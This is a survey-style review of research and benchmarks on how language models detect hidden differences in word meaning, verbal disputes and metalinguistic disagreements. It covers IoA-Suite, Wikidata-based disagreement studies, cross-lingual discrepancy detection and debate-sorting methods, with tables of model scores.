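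Results were less clear with real documents. On 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, supplying the definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but also turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the answer keys were doubtful too. When two models checked 20 questions from each source, both agreed with the answer key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions, 13 of the contract questions and only three of the questions from Reddit communities' glossaries. These results favour setting the meanings before writing the items over extracting them from existing text, though someone should still check that each finished item supports its label.

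Wu and Xiao's questions have no second speaker, so they do not directly test whether a model can diagnose a dispute. In an open dispute, two people who know the same facts contradict each other, which gives the model a clue that a contract clause does not. That clue is also missing from a verbal agreement, where two people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, so the model is in much the same position as the reader of the trademark clause.

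## Benchmark results on hidden differences in meaning

Before an engineer starts debugging a client's software, a technical lead tells him to learn Torch, and he says he will. The lead means Lua-Torch, which the client's old codebase uses, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch. Their conversation shows no sign of a problem, because each thinks it is obvious which Torch they are discussing.

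*Illusion of Alignment* opens with this example of a verbal agreement. It introduces IoA-Suite, a benchmark published in August 2026 that tests whether language models can find such hidden differences in meaning. The speakers in it seem to agree but actually disagree, which is the reverse of a verbal dispute. It is still the closest thing to a large test of verbal disputes with planted divergences (differences fixed in advance).

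### How the dialogues are made

Each speaker in IoA-Suite has a public profile, which gives a role and expertise, and a private side, which consists of unspoken goals and assumptions. For any issue ι that the dialogue raises, *c*<sub>i</sub>(ι) stands for what speaker *i* would commit to after the conversation. The hidden disagreements are the issues on which the commitments differ:

*M* = {ι : *c*<sub>i</sub>(ι) ≠ *c*<sub>j</sub>(ι) for some speakers *i* and *j*}

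This definition is broader than verbal agreement. Kocurek's rule separates a speaker's beliefs from their interpretation of words, but a commitment combines the two. The lead and the engineer would have a hidden disagreement if they meant different things by "Torch", or if they meant the same thing but had different ideas about how much of it the engineer should learn.

The researchers generated the dialogues in two stages, both with GPT-5.4. In the first stage, they gave the model the title and abstract of a scholarly publication, a professional domain such as law or medicine, and a type of meeting such as planning or troubleshooting. The model invented two participants and two to four divergences between them. At least one divergence in each dialogue had to involve a term that the participants used for different things. The researchers told the model to exclude anything that a competent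 team would normally discuss, such as which dataset to use, and to choose details that both people would think too obvious to mention.

In the second stage, GPT-5.4 wrote the conversation and each speaker's private thoughts at every turn. The speakers could spell out what they meant in their thoughts but never aloud.

GPT-5.4 also judged the output of each stage. Every planted divergence needed full marks for subtlety, specificity and believability. Every dialogue needed full marks for naturalness, keeping the divergences hidden, mentioning all of them, and consistency with the profiles. The researchers retried failed items once and discarded those that failed again. This left 1,200 dialogues for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing, spread evenly over six domains and five types of meeting. The three sets share no source publications.

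Outside judges gave slightly lower scores than GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview re-scored the test set and gave an average of 2.65 out of 3 for subtlety and 2.66 for keeping the divergences hidden. Two PhD students rated 60 of the dialogues and gave an average of 2.45 for keeping the divergences hidden, where a score of 2 means a careful listener might have asked for clarification. Gemini and the students gave the two interpretations almost full marks for being distinct and believable.

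The judge is instructed to assess only whether the other speaker would assume agreement, so none of these ratings measures whether a reader could work out the difference in meaning from the dialogue. In one test dialogue, two colleagues at an investment firm agree on an "internal pilot". One means a simulated portfolio and the other means an account with the firm's real money. The researchers acknowledge that the transcript has no evidence either way, so a model can only guess that the phrase might be a problem. In the dispute between Amir and Beth, by contrast, a careful reader can infer what each means by "reliable" from their verdicts on a second month.

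### Questions instead of verdicts

A model that looks for contradictions or hesitation in such a transcript will conclude that everyone agrees. Asking the speakers whether they disagree doesn't help either, because they don't know. The researchers therefore had the tested model write multiple-choice questions that would reveal the difference through the speakers' answers. The procedure has four steps.

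1. The tested model reads the transcript and the public profiles, and writes as many questions as it likes, each with two to four options.
2. A second model, Gemini-3-Flash, answers the questions once as each speaker. It sees that speaker's private goals, assumptions and thoughts, but only the public profile of the other speaker.
3. A program checks whether the two speakers chose different options.
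4. Where they did, GPT-5.4 acts as a filter. It rejects the question if the difference in answers comes from poor wording, if the speakers had already debated the point openly, or if an earlier question had covered it. It then checks whether the question matches one of the planted divergences.

The speakers' answers determine whether they disagree, so no model has to decide that. Fixed options also remove the need to judge whether two free-form answers mean the same thing.

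Let *A* be the number of questions that pass the filter and match a planted divergence, and *C* the number that either got the same answer from both speakers or failed the filter. Precision (*P*) is *A*/(*A* + *C*). Recall (*R*) is the share of planted divergences that at least one question matched. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. The published F1 figures are averages over dialogues, so they differ slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

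The score leaves out questions that pass the filter but match nothing on the planted list. These may well reveal real differences that arose while GPT-5.4 was writing the dialogue, but there is no answer key to check them against. GPT-5.4 wrote 0.36 such questions per dialogue, the most of any model tested.

In one of the published test dialogues, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, work on software that looks for insider trading. Analysts have complained that it sends them repetitive cases. Nina and Leo agree to reduce "redundant output" and to check the result on "the last two weeks". Nina uses "redundant output" to mean several cases that give analysts the same story, while Leo uses it to mean repeated links in the underlying graph of people and trades. Nina takes "the last two weeks" to mean the last two calendar weeks by processing date, while Leo takes it to mean the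 latest complete two weeks of transactions. The dialogue contains two more planted differences in meaning.

IoA-Prober-8B, a small model that the researchers trained for the task, wrote five questions about this dialogue. Four matched the four planted divergences and the fifth repeated one of them, so its precision was 0.80, its recall 1.00 and its F1 0.89. GPT-5.4 wrote 12 questions and scored zero. Nina and Leo gave the same answer to six of them. Three revealed differences that had not been planted, so they did not count. The filter rejected the other three because it classified the difference as already visible in the transcript.

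Those last three questions concerned two of the planted divergences for which IoA-Prober-8B had received credit, so the filter treated the same divergences as hidden when IoA-Prober-8B asked about them and as visible when GPT-5.4 did. If it had credited GPT-5.4 with one question on each, GPT-5.4's F1 on this dialogue would have been about 0.31. This is only one dialogue, but it shows how much a score can depend on how the filter classifies a divergence.

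The simulated speakers were more consistent. When the researchers repeated 173 questions five times, about 97% of the answers matched the speaker's most common answer. Shuffling the questions and options left the outcome unchanged for about 93% of questions. These checks show that Gemini-3-Flash simulates the speakers consistently, but not that real people with the same assumptions would answer the same way.

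### How the models scored

The researchers compared this procedure with direct prompting, in which the model lists the hidden disagreements it finds. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

| Model | Direct prompting, F1 | Questions, precision | Questions, recall | Questions, F1 | Questions per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
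| Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview | 33.8 | 46.5 | 40.4 | 43.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.3 | 43.9 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.8 | 34.9 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 39.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.4 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 38.1 | 3.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 37.5 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 2.6 |

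Every model did better when it wrote questions than when it gave verdicts, with an average gain of 13.5 points, and recall rose for every model too. The researchers take this as evidence that questions give a more reliable signal, which seems right for a tool people would use after a meeting.

The gain is harder to interpret as a measure of understanding, though, because writing a question is easier than diagnosing a difference. A model that asks what "redundant output" refers to and offers two sensible options can score without knowing which option Nina would choose, or whether she and Leo differ at all. The simulated speakers, who have the private information, answer the question. The 49.5% therefore measures how well GPT-5.4 picks out places where two people might differ and writes options that separate them, not how often it could say what each of them means.

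GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini wrote almost six questions per dialogue, while the Gemini models wrote fewer than four. Some of GPT-5.4's lead in recall probably comes from writing more questions.

### The missing private context

To find out what held the models back, the researchers gave three of them information that an outside observer would not have. In some runs they added the speakers' private thoughts to the transcript, in others they added the speakers' goals and assumptions to the profiles, and in others they did both. The F1 scores, in percent, rose steeply:

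| Information given | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and public profiles only | 49.5 | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| With private thoughts | 74.1 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
| With private goals and assumptions | 82.0 | 82.0 | 75.8 |
| With both | 84.4 | 82.1 | 76.4 |

Qwen3-8B, the weakest model tested, did far better when given the speakers' goals and assumptions than GPT-5.4 did without them. The researchers conclude that models struggle mainly because the dialogue doesn't reveal the speakers' private context, and that the task mainly requires inferring other people's perspectives.

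The first half of that conclusion is well supported. But the private assumptions often come close to stating the planted difference, so a model that has both speakers' assumptions only needs to compare them and turn the mismatch into a question. The experiment shows that models can do this, but it cannot show how much a very good reader could have inferred from the transcript alone. In cases like the "internal pilot", that may be nothing. Nobody has reported how well people do on the same 300 dialogues, so it is hard to say whether 49.5% is a poor score.

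Having both sides' information does not always help this much. The closest comparison with real human dialogue uses the HCRC MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations from 1991. In each, one person describes a route to another, whose map has slightly different landmarks. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) used GPT-5 to label about 13,000 references to landmarks with what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. In one case, the speaker's map shows two parked vans and the listener's shows one. The speaker says to go to the parked van, and the listener acknowledges this but has the wrong van in mind. They mean the same thing by "parked van" and differ only about which van the speaker is referring to. Such misunderstandings occurred in only 1.8% of all references, but in 12% of references to landmarks that appeared twice on one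 map.

Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, tested GPT-5 and two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-4-Scout, on 200 of these references. The models' F1 scores were 47 to 69 points lower when they were given both maps than when they were given only the speaker's. The researchers conclude that having the right perspective matters more than having every perspective.

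However, the model's task differed between the two conditions. With both maps, it had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark. When it had only the speaker's map, it just had to say whether the expression was ambiguous there, which requires little more than noticing that the map shows two vans.

A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 and Gemma-4-31B worked out which landmark the expression referred to on each map separately, and the test flagged a problem if the two results differed. This caught all 13 misunderstandings that the speakers later repaired. With both maps at once, GPT-5 caught 12 and Gemma-4-31B only five. Thirteen cases are very few, and the reported scores don't count false alarms. Still, the result suggests an easy variation for tests of verbal disputes, in which the model interprets each speaker separately before comparing them.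 It also suggests that private context helped so much in IoA-Suite partly because it plainly stated what each speaker assumed, whereas the model has to work that out from a map.

### Training a small model to ask

The researchers trained IoA-Prober-8B from Qwen3-8B. They first trained it to imitate questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 of the training dialogues, leaving out questions that failed the filter or that both speakers answered the same way. Then they used reinforcement learning on all 1,200 training dialogues. For each dialogue, the model wrote five sets of questions, the scoring procedure gave each set an F1 score, and training made the higher-scoring sets more likely.

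This raised its F1 on the test set from 28.0% to 51.8%. Imitation alone reached at most 38.1%, and reinforcement learning alone reached 31.3%. The final score is slightly above GPT-5.4's 49.5%, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

After training, Qwen3-8B found 451 planted divergences that it had missed before. Of these, 206 involved parts of the conversation that it had never asked about before training, and the other 245 came from better questions about parts it had already targeted. The share of its failed questions that got the same answer from both speakers fell from 59.4% to 35.9%, while the share that repeated an earlier question rose from 2.4% to 24.1%.

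The training rewards came from a version of the same simulator and from a smaller GPT model acting as the filter. GPT-5.4 had also written the training and test dialogues in the same way. IoA-Prober-8B may therefore have learned some habits that suit this procedure, as well as a more general skill. Participants in 18 real meetings also confirmed more of its discoveries than of GPT-5.4's, so at least some of what it learned is useful outside this procedure.

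### How much of the benchmark is about word meaning

The researchers sorted the planted divergences in the test set into six types, which cover all but 0.2% of them. The last four columns give the percentage of each type that a model found by writing questions.

| Type | What the speakers differ about | Share of test set | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B | Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
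| Definitional | What a term means | 24.2% | 61.5 | 49.1 | 41.2 | 25.8 |
| Referential | Which particular thing or event they are discussing | 15.8% | 35.8 | 37.4 | 25.3 | 16.3 |
| Criterial | The standard for having met a shared goal | 23.3% | 67.1 | 65.4 | 43.9 | 24.3 |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 18.2% | 61.0 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 26.1 |
| Presuppositional | What they can take for granted | 4.8% | 51.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 17.2 |
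| Procedural | How to carry out a task | 13.3% | 58.8 | 58.1 | 40.6 | 23.8 |

Only the definitional cases, about a quarter of the total, are clearly about the meaning of a word. GPT-5.4 found 61.5% of these and IoA-Prober-8B found 49.1%, so IoA-Prober-8B has the highest overall score but is not the best at finding differences in meaning. Training improved its recall least on the referential and definitional types, by 21.1 and 23.3 points, compared with 41.1 for the criterial type. There are no precision figures by type, because a question that finds nothing can't be assigned to a type.

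The boundary between the types is not sharp. Anna and Ben, who apply different standards to the word "reliable", could count as a definitional case or a criterial one. The design called for at least one definitional divergence in every dialogue, but the 300 test dialogues, with at most four planted divergences each, can contain no more than 290. Some that GPT-5.4 planted as differences over a term must therefore have been classified as another type. On Chalmers's broad definition, a fair number of the criterial and scopal cases might also concern the meaning of a phrase, so a quarter is probably a low estimate of the share that concern meaning. A procedural difference, such as two plans for the same repair, would usually not concern meaning.

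The researchers also tested whether a model could do well just by looking for ambiguous words. Their simplest baseline ranked the noun phrases in a dialogue by how many senses they have in WordNet, a large lexical database, and had GPT-5.4 write questions about the top four. It reached an F1 of 2.2%. The low score is unsurprising because WordNet doesn't record what individual speakers mean by a phrase, such as what Nina and Leo each mean by "redundant output".

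In a stronger baseline, the model itself chose the four expressions most open to different interpretations. With this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 49.5% to 9.7% and Qwen3-8B from 28.0% to 12.7%, but Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview fell only from 43.0% to 39.9%.

GPT-5.4 chose the expressions nearly as well as Gemini. Its choices overlapped with the planted ones 43.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemini. The models differed more in the options they wrote. GPT-5.4 often listed general senses of an expression, so both speakers' interpretations fell under the same option. Gemini more often wrote options that separated the two interpretations.

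The researchers conclude that finding hidden disagreement takes more than spotting ambiguous words. The other two results support this more strongly than Gemini's, because Gemini did nearly as well looking for ambiguous expressions as it did with the full method. GPT-5.4's low score may also be partly due to how it responded to this particular instruction. The results show most clearly that finding the right expression and working out what two particular people mean by it are separate skills. GPT-5.4 failed at the second, and a test of verbal disputes that scores only whether a model names the disputed word would miss that failure.

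### From hidden agreement to open dispute

Every dialogue in IoA-Suite contains planted divergences, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether models over-diagnose misunderstandings. It has no dialogues in which the speakers simply agree, or in which they contradict each other because they disagree about the facts. A model that treats every conversation as hiding a misunderstanding will lose some precision through badly aimed questions, but it is never tested on a dialogue that has none.

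An open dispute would also require somewhat different skills. Suppose that Nina and Leo's team bundles duplicate cases before they reach the analysts but doesn't change the graph. Nina says that redundant output has dropped, and Leo says that it hasn't. They agree about what the software now does, so their dispute is verbal, and it comes from the same meanings that GPT-5.4 planted. It is easier to notice than the original divergence, because the contradiction shows where to look. But the model also has to check whether Nina and Leo agree about the facts, which IoA-Suite doesn't test. A model could do better or worse on such disputes than its benchmark score suggests.

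Designers could convert many of the existing items in this way, since the private profiles already record what each speaker means. No published benchmark appears to do so, or to test apparent disagreements with planted meanings on a similar scale. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing for shared meaning by asking two AI agents to apply a term to the same observable events, and certifying the term for use between them if they contradict each other rarely enough. Designers could use this method to check that two simulated speakers use a word differently, but it involves no dispute for a model to diagnose.

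There also appear to be no published IoA-Suite results for newer models such as GPT-6-astra. The scores above are for GPT-5.4 and models of about the same age or older. A rerun would be fairly easy because the researchers have released their code and data. It should use a different model as the filter, since GPT-5.4 wrote the dialogues, judged their quality, was one of the models tested and helped to mark the answers.

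## Sorting factual from terminological conflicts in existing text

Existing text can show how often real disputes arise because people use a word differently, and how people phrase them. Designers who write their own test disputes have to guess both, but they know which disputes are verbal because they planted the difference in meaning. In existing text, writers seldom say what they meant by a word, so someone else has to infer whether a dispute is factual or verbal. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (Allen and Groth, 2025) was an early attempt to do this, using statements that language models had wrongly rejected as false.

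### Why models reject true statements

Allen and Groth took their statements from Wikidata, a free online database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (chocolate, made from material, sugar). Researchers often check models' answers against databases like this and count every mismatch as a factual error. Allen and Groth suspected that some mismatches are metalinguistic disagreements, which are about the meaning of a term rather than the facts. These are close to verbal disputes, except that one side is a database.

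The study sampled 250 statements, each paired with a Wikipedia abstract on the same subject. In July 2024, nine models read the abstracts, judged whether each statement was true and explained their answers. GPT-4o then decided whether an explanation indicated a disagreement about meaning. It found such a disagreement for 4.0% to 26.4% of the statements, depending on the model, with a mean of 9.7%. The last column below shows the number of these disagreements divided by the number of statements the model rejected.

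| Model | Statements rejected (of 250) | Classed as about meaning | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51 | 14 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75 | 29 | 39% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78 | 29 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 126 | 66 | 52% |

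Across all nine models, that is 219 of 554 rejections, or 40%. If the judge was right, those 219 apparent factual errors were really about words.

Claude 3 Haiku rejected the statement about chocolate and sugar, explaining that, according to the abstract, chocolate comes from cacao seeds, and sugar goes into sweet chocolate but is not a primary ingredient. Allen and Groth take this to be a disagreement about the meaning of "made from material", which the model applies only to primary ingredients. The elimination test seems to support them, because without that phrase it is hard to find anything about chocolate on which the model and Wikidata differ.

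The same explanation also fits two other diagnoses. The ambiguous word could be "chocolate", which may mean ground cacao or the sweetened product sold in shops. Or there may be no difference in meaning, and the model may have treated an unsupported statement as a false one, since its output also included the remark that the abstract never mentions sugar as a material of chocolate. We can't ask the speaker which diagnosis is right, because a database entry has no speaker.

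Allen and Groth's other example is less convincing. Claude 3 Haiku denied that James II of England was "followed by" Mary II, on the grounds that "followed by" implies direct succession and Mary had "replaced" James after his removal in 1688. But someone who replaces a king normally counts as his direct successor, so the statement seems true on the model's definition. The denial looks more like muddled reasoning than a different use of "followed by".

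No human checked the judge's labels, and without a check the rates are very hard to interpret. Let *p* be the true share of rejections that concern meaning, *s* the share of these that the judge catches, and *f* the share of the other rejections that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

The judge flagged 10 of GPT-4o's own 26 rejections as concerning meaning, so *q* is 0.385. If the judge catches 90% of the rejections that really concern meaning and wrongly flags 35% of the others, only about 6% of the rejections concern meaning. If it catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%, the figure is about 61%. Nobody has measured these two rates, *s* and *f*. Comparisons between models are no safer, because the judge may make more mistakes with weaker models' explanations.

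Models also tend to judge unclear texts less reliably. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies where the coders were fairly consistent, the models' agreement with a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided the other coders. Much of that drop probably comes from ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions, so using human labels would not remove all the uncertainty.

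Allen and Groth acknowledge the lack of human validation. They add that the judge may have mistaken hallucinations or misreadings of the abstract for disagreements about meaning, and that 250 statements is a small sample. They say that a proper benchmark would need:

- clear cases of factual disagreement, metalinguistic disagreement and agreement, labelled by human experts, with a measure of how far the annotators agree
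- statements from several databases and subject areas, each with its context
- ambiguous statements, facts that change over time, and words of degree such as "tall"
- cases with no disagreement about meaning, to catch false alarms.

As a first step, Allen and Groth planned to show crowdworkers a summary of a Wikipedia page and a statement from Wikidata. Workers who disagreed with the statement would say whether they disputed the facts or the meaning of a term. These self-reports are better evidence than a judge's guess about someone else's reasons, but they would not show whether GPT-4o had interpreted the models' explanations correctly. Allen and Groth released a proof of concept, but no finished benchmark appears to have followed.

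### Conflicting answers that are both right

Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, did collect human labels, but for a related task. They studied the sources behind Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal and infant health in English and Spanish. Their system, MIND, writes a yes-or-no question from an English passage, retrieves Spanish passages on the same topic and answers the question from each source. A model then labels the pair of answers as a contradiction, a cultural discrepancy, no discrepancy or not enough information. Cultural discrepancies include differences in policy and institutional practice as well as in values.

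The researchers first tried the labelling step on 185 constructed items. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Label | Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 93.5 | 88.3 | 96.2 |
| Cultural discrepancy | 88.9 | 80.9 | 86.9 |
| Not enough information | 82.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| No discrepancy | 98.0 | 96.1 | 94.2 |

Crowdworkers labelled these items and a sample of MIND's output from the real sources. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.743, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

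The high scores come from the constructed items, which GPT-4o wrote. Their topics probably helped, because a model could get many of the items right from the topic alone. The contradictions came from encyclopedic claims, such as whether *Beautiful* is a film from 2000, while the cultural discrepancies came from an ethnographic database and involved questions such as who makes the pottery in a society.

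The categories were much less stable on the health sources. GPT-4o flagged no discrepancies of either kind in the sample, and annotators often relabelled the other models' cultural discrepancies as contradictions or as no discrepancy. One question was whether all newborns must undergo heart screening. The English answer was yes, while the Spanish answer was no, because California only requires health professionals to offer the test. Annotators called this a contradiction, but Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues point out that each answer can be correct in its own jurisdiction.

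As in a verbal dispute, the conflict disappears once somebody adds what the answers left out, but "required" seems to mean the same thing in both answers. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) raises the same difficulty with "sober", which could have two meanings, one for alcohol and one for other drugs, or a single meaning with the substance left unstated. Anyone labelling verbal disputes in existing text needs a rule for such cases, or the labels will depend on each annotator's theory of meaning.

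MIND also found a case in Wikipedia that is closer to a verbal dispute. English pages describe Anglo-American Freemasonry as requiring belief in a supreme being, while German pages report that Liberal Freemasonry, a different branch, does not. Two readers who knew all this could still argue over whether "Freemasonry" requires such a belief, but they would be disagreeing about which lodges the word covers.

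In a larger run on the health sources, MIND flagged 257 pairs as contradictions and 138 as cultural discrepancies, and found no discrepancy in 14,240. The flagged pairs were 1.8% and 0.9% of those with enough information to compare, but these counts predate human correction of the labels, and some flags were false. Search results conflict far more often. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions on Google bring up conflicting evidence. It also cites a dataset in which more than half of ordinary questions were ambiguous, though often because of names and events, as when two people are called George Washington. These figures give some idea of how common conflicts are in existing text, but none of them isolates differences in word meaning.

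### Fact, value or definition

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) make the most detailed attempt to sort a public debate by type of disagreement in *Why They Disagree*. They used models to summarise what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks of AI, and to break each argument into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, causal claims, evaluations or definitions. The models then followed three steps to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, including arguments by people who had never met.

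1. Decide whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
2. Find the points on which the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same proposition, and label each by type.
3. Mark a point as a root if it would not disappear when the speakers resolved some other point.

DeepSeek and Claude models did each step independently, and GPT-4.1 made the final decision.

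| Debate | Pairs compared | Pairs that disagree | Definitional share of roots | Definitional share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% | 10.4% | 4.1% |

Most root disagreements about existential risk and jobs were over causes and forecasts. Definitional disagreements were more common in the debate over relationships, where speakers differed about what counts as genuine human connection, but that debate is small and the difference is not statistically significant.

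The procedure tends to remove verbal disputes, so these low percentages do not show that such disputes are rare. Amir and Beth contradict each other about whether their online service was reliable, but one person could consistently hold that it was reliable in Amir's sense and unreliable in Beth's. A model that distinguishes the two senses should therefore discard the pair at the first step, while a model that misses them will keep the pair and look for another cause. The second step also requires conflicting claims about the same proposition, which many verbal disputes lack. The definitional label is left mainly for cases where the speakers' definitions conflict, and the speakers had left about 40% of the definitional premises unstated. Koçak and colleagues suggest that so many relationship pairs failed the first step because the two sides were making different claims.

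The boundary between definitions and values is also uncertain. Eugenia Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, while Andrew Huberman argued that real human interaction is preferable. The models labelled every disagreement between the two as evaluative. But Koçak and colleagues describe Huberman as contesting whether results achieved with an artificial partner "count as the good" in question, which one could equally call a disagreement about what connection is.

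Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the type labels. When the models found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 83% to 87% of the time. Because definitional conflicts are rare, this is weak evidence that the models label them reliably. Two models could disagree about every definitional case in the existential risk debate and still agree on most of the others.

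*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts disagreements into value conflicts, differences of definition, gaps in assumptions and differences of priority. The tool compares how six political worldviews would treat an argument, using definitions supplied for each worldview. For example, "freedom" is the absence of coercion for the libertarian and the capability to flourish for the social democrat. The model therefore doesn't have to find the differences in meaning itself. In a trial, 52 participants rated the analysis 4.07 out of 5 for ease of understanding, but the researchers left evaluating its correctness for future work.

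Other schemes have no category for verbal disputes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a model to sort claims from an online debate forum into fact, value and policy, so a dispute over a word has to be put in one of those three. *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) found in experiments with short written scenarios that people can tell conflicts over causes from conflicts over values. PromptLayer's summary of follow-up work, *Can AI Accurately Diagnose Conflict?* (2024), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this too but overestimated the role of facts. Neither result shows whether people or models would have recognised a difference in meaning.

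### Two senses in one argument

Equivocation is a fallacy in which an argument seems valid only because a word changes its meaning. For example, feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. *Missci* (2024), a dataset about misrepresented science, describes equivocation as using a term that means one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion. In a verbal dispute, two people use the same term with different meanings. Detecting equivocation should therefore require some of the same skill as detecting verbal disputes, and several fallacy benchmarks include equivocation.

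Fallacy classification datasets are not good measures of whether a model can detect a word being used in two senses. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) records that the definition of equivocation in LOGIC, a common dataset, covers ambiguous language in general as well as changes of meaning, so a model can earn credit for noticing vague wording without finding two senses. Equivocation is also only one of many labels, for instance in *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), so a model's overall score is weak evidence of how well it detects equivocation. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) simplifies further by assuming that every bad argument commits exactly one fallacy.

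*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) is stricter. Its human checkers accept an equivocation only if the argument exploits a word with several meanings, such as "light", which can refer to weight or to what we see by. This makes the labels more trustworthy but favours words whose senses any dictionary separates. Anna and Ben use "reliable" in senses that a dictionary would not separate. Each also reasons correctly from their own meaning, so there is no bad inference for a model to detect.

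### When speakers query a word themselves

When people stop to discuss what a word means, the text does contain evidence of what they meant. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025), in *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, tried to find the remarks that start such discussions, for example "What do you mean by …?" They used NeWMe, a collection drawn from phone calls, the British National Corpus and a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Searches for typical phrases had produced nearly 7,800 candidates, and two expert annotators identified 404 of them (about 5%) as full discussions of a word's meaning.

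Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues report in *Le corpus NeWMe* that spoken discussions about a word's meaning mostly began because somebody had not understood the word. In the online debates, most began with a disagreement about what a word should mean or how somebody had used it, so debate forums are the better place to look for verbal disputes.

The best model that Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel trained reached an F1 of only 49%. Three open models that they prompted without training scored between 6% and 12%, about the same as or worse than a baseline built on the search phrases. Only 98 of the 4,410 test remarks were genuine, so even a low rate of false alarms would greatly reduce F1. One model, OLMo-2-7B, found about a third of the genuine remarks, but only 7% of the remarks it flagged were correct. All three prompted models are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so their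 scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A collection of this kind leaves out every verbal dispute that the speakers didn't notice, but it could still supply test items with realistic wording and better-supported answers. A designer could show a model the conversation up to the point where somebody questions a word, ask what each speaker means by it, and compare the answer with what the speakers later said. If the speakers never explained what they meant, someone would have to ask them.

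## Whether models call real disagreements merely semantic

A model can be wrong in two ways when it tells two people that their argument is "just semantics". They may disagree about facts or values, as Anna and Ben do about how often the bus company cancels buses. Or their dispute may really be verbal, because they agree on all the facts, but something important depends on whose use of the word prevails. Both mistakes are over-diagnosis, but a test should count them separately because a model can make the second even after correctly recognizing that the dispute is verbal.

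### Arguing about a word by using it

People often argue about how to use a word without saying so. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) calls this a metalinguistic negotiation. In one of its examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili. Oscar says that it's spicy, and Callie says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and no fact determines how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. But the label has consequences, because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice. By calling the chili spicy, Oscar recommends a threshold for the word, and Callie rejects it.

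Some disputes about applying a word are factual disagreements about usage rather than negotiations. Two guests at a party might disagree about whether a man counts as tall "around here" because each is trying to report the local standard, and one of them may be wrong.

Plunkett and Sundell's most serious example is a policy debate in which one speaker says that waterboarding is torture and another denies it. The first uses the United Nations definition, under which torture is inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Both may know exactly what interrogators do to the prisoner, and each says something true by their own definition.

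When two speakers disagree about whether waterboarding is torture because they define "torture" differently, they still have to decide which definition suits a moral or legal discussion of how to treat prisoners. As Plunkett and Sundell point out, using "torture" in a way that excludes waterboarding conveys that waterboarding is, in the relevant sense, unproblematic. A model is therefore right to report two definitions but wrong to conclude, as William James would have, that separating them ends the argument.

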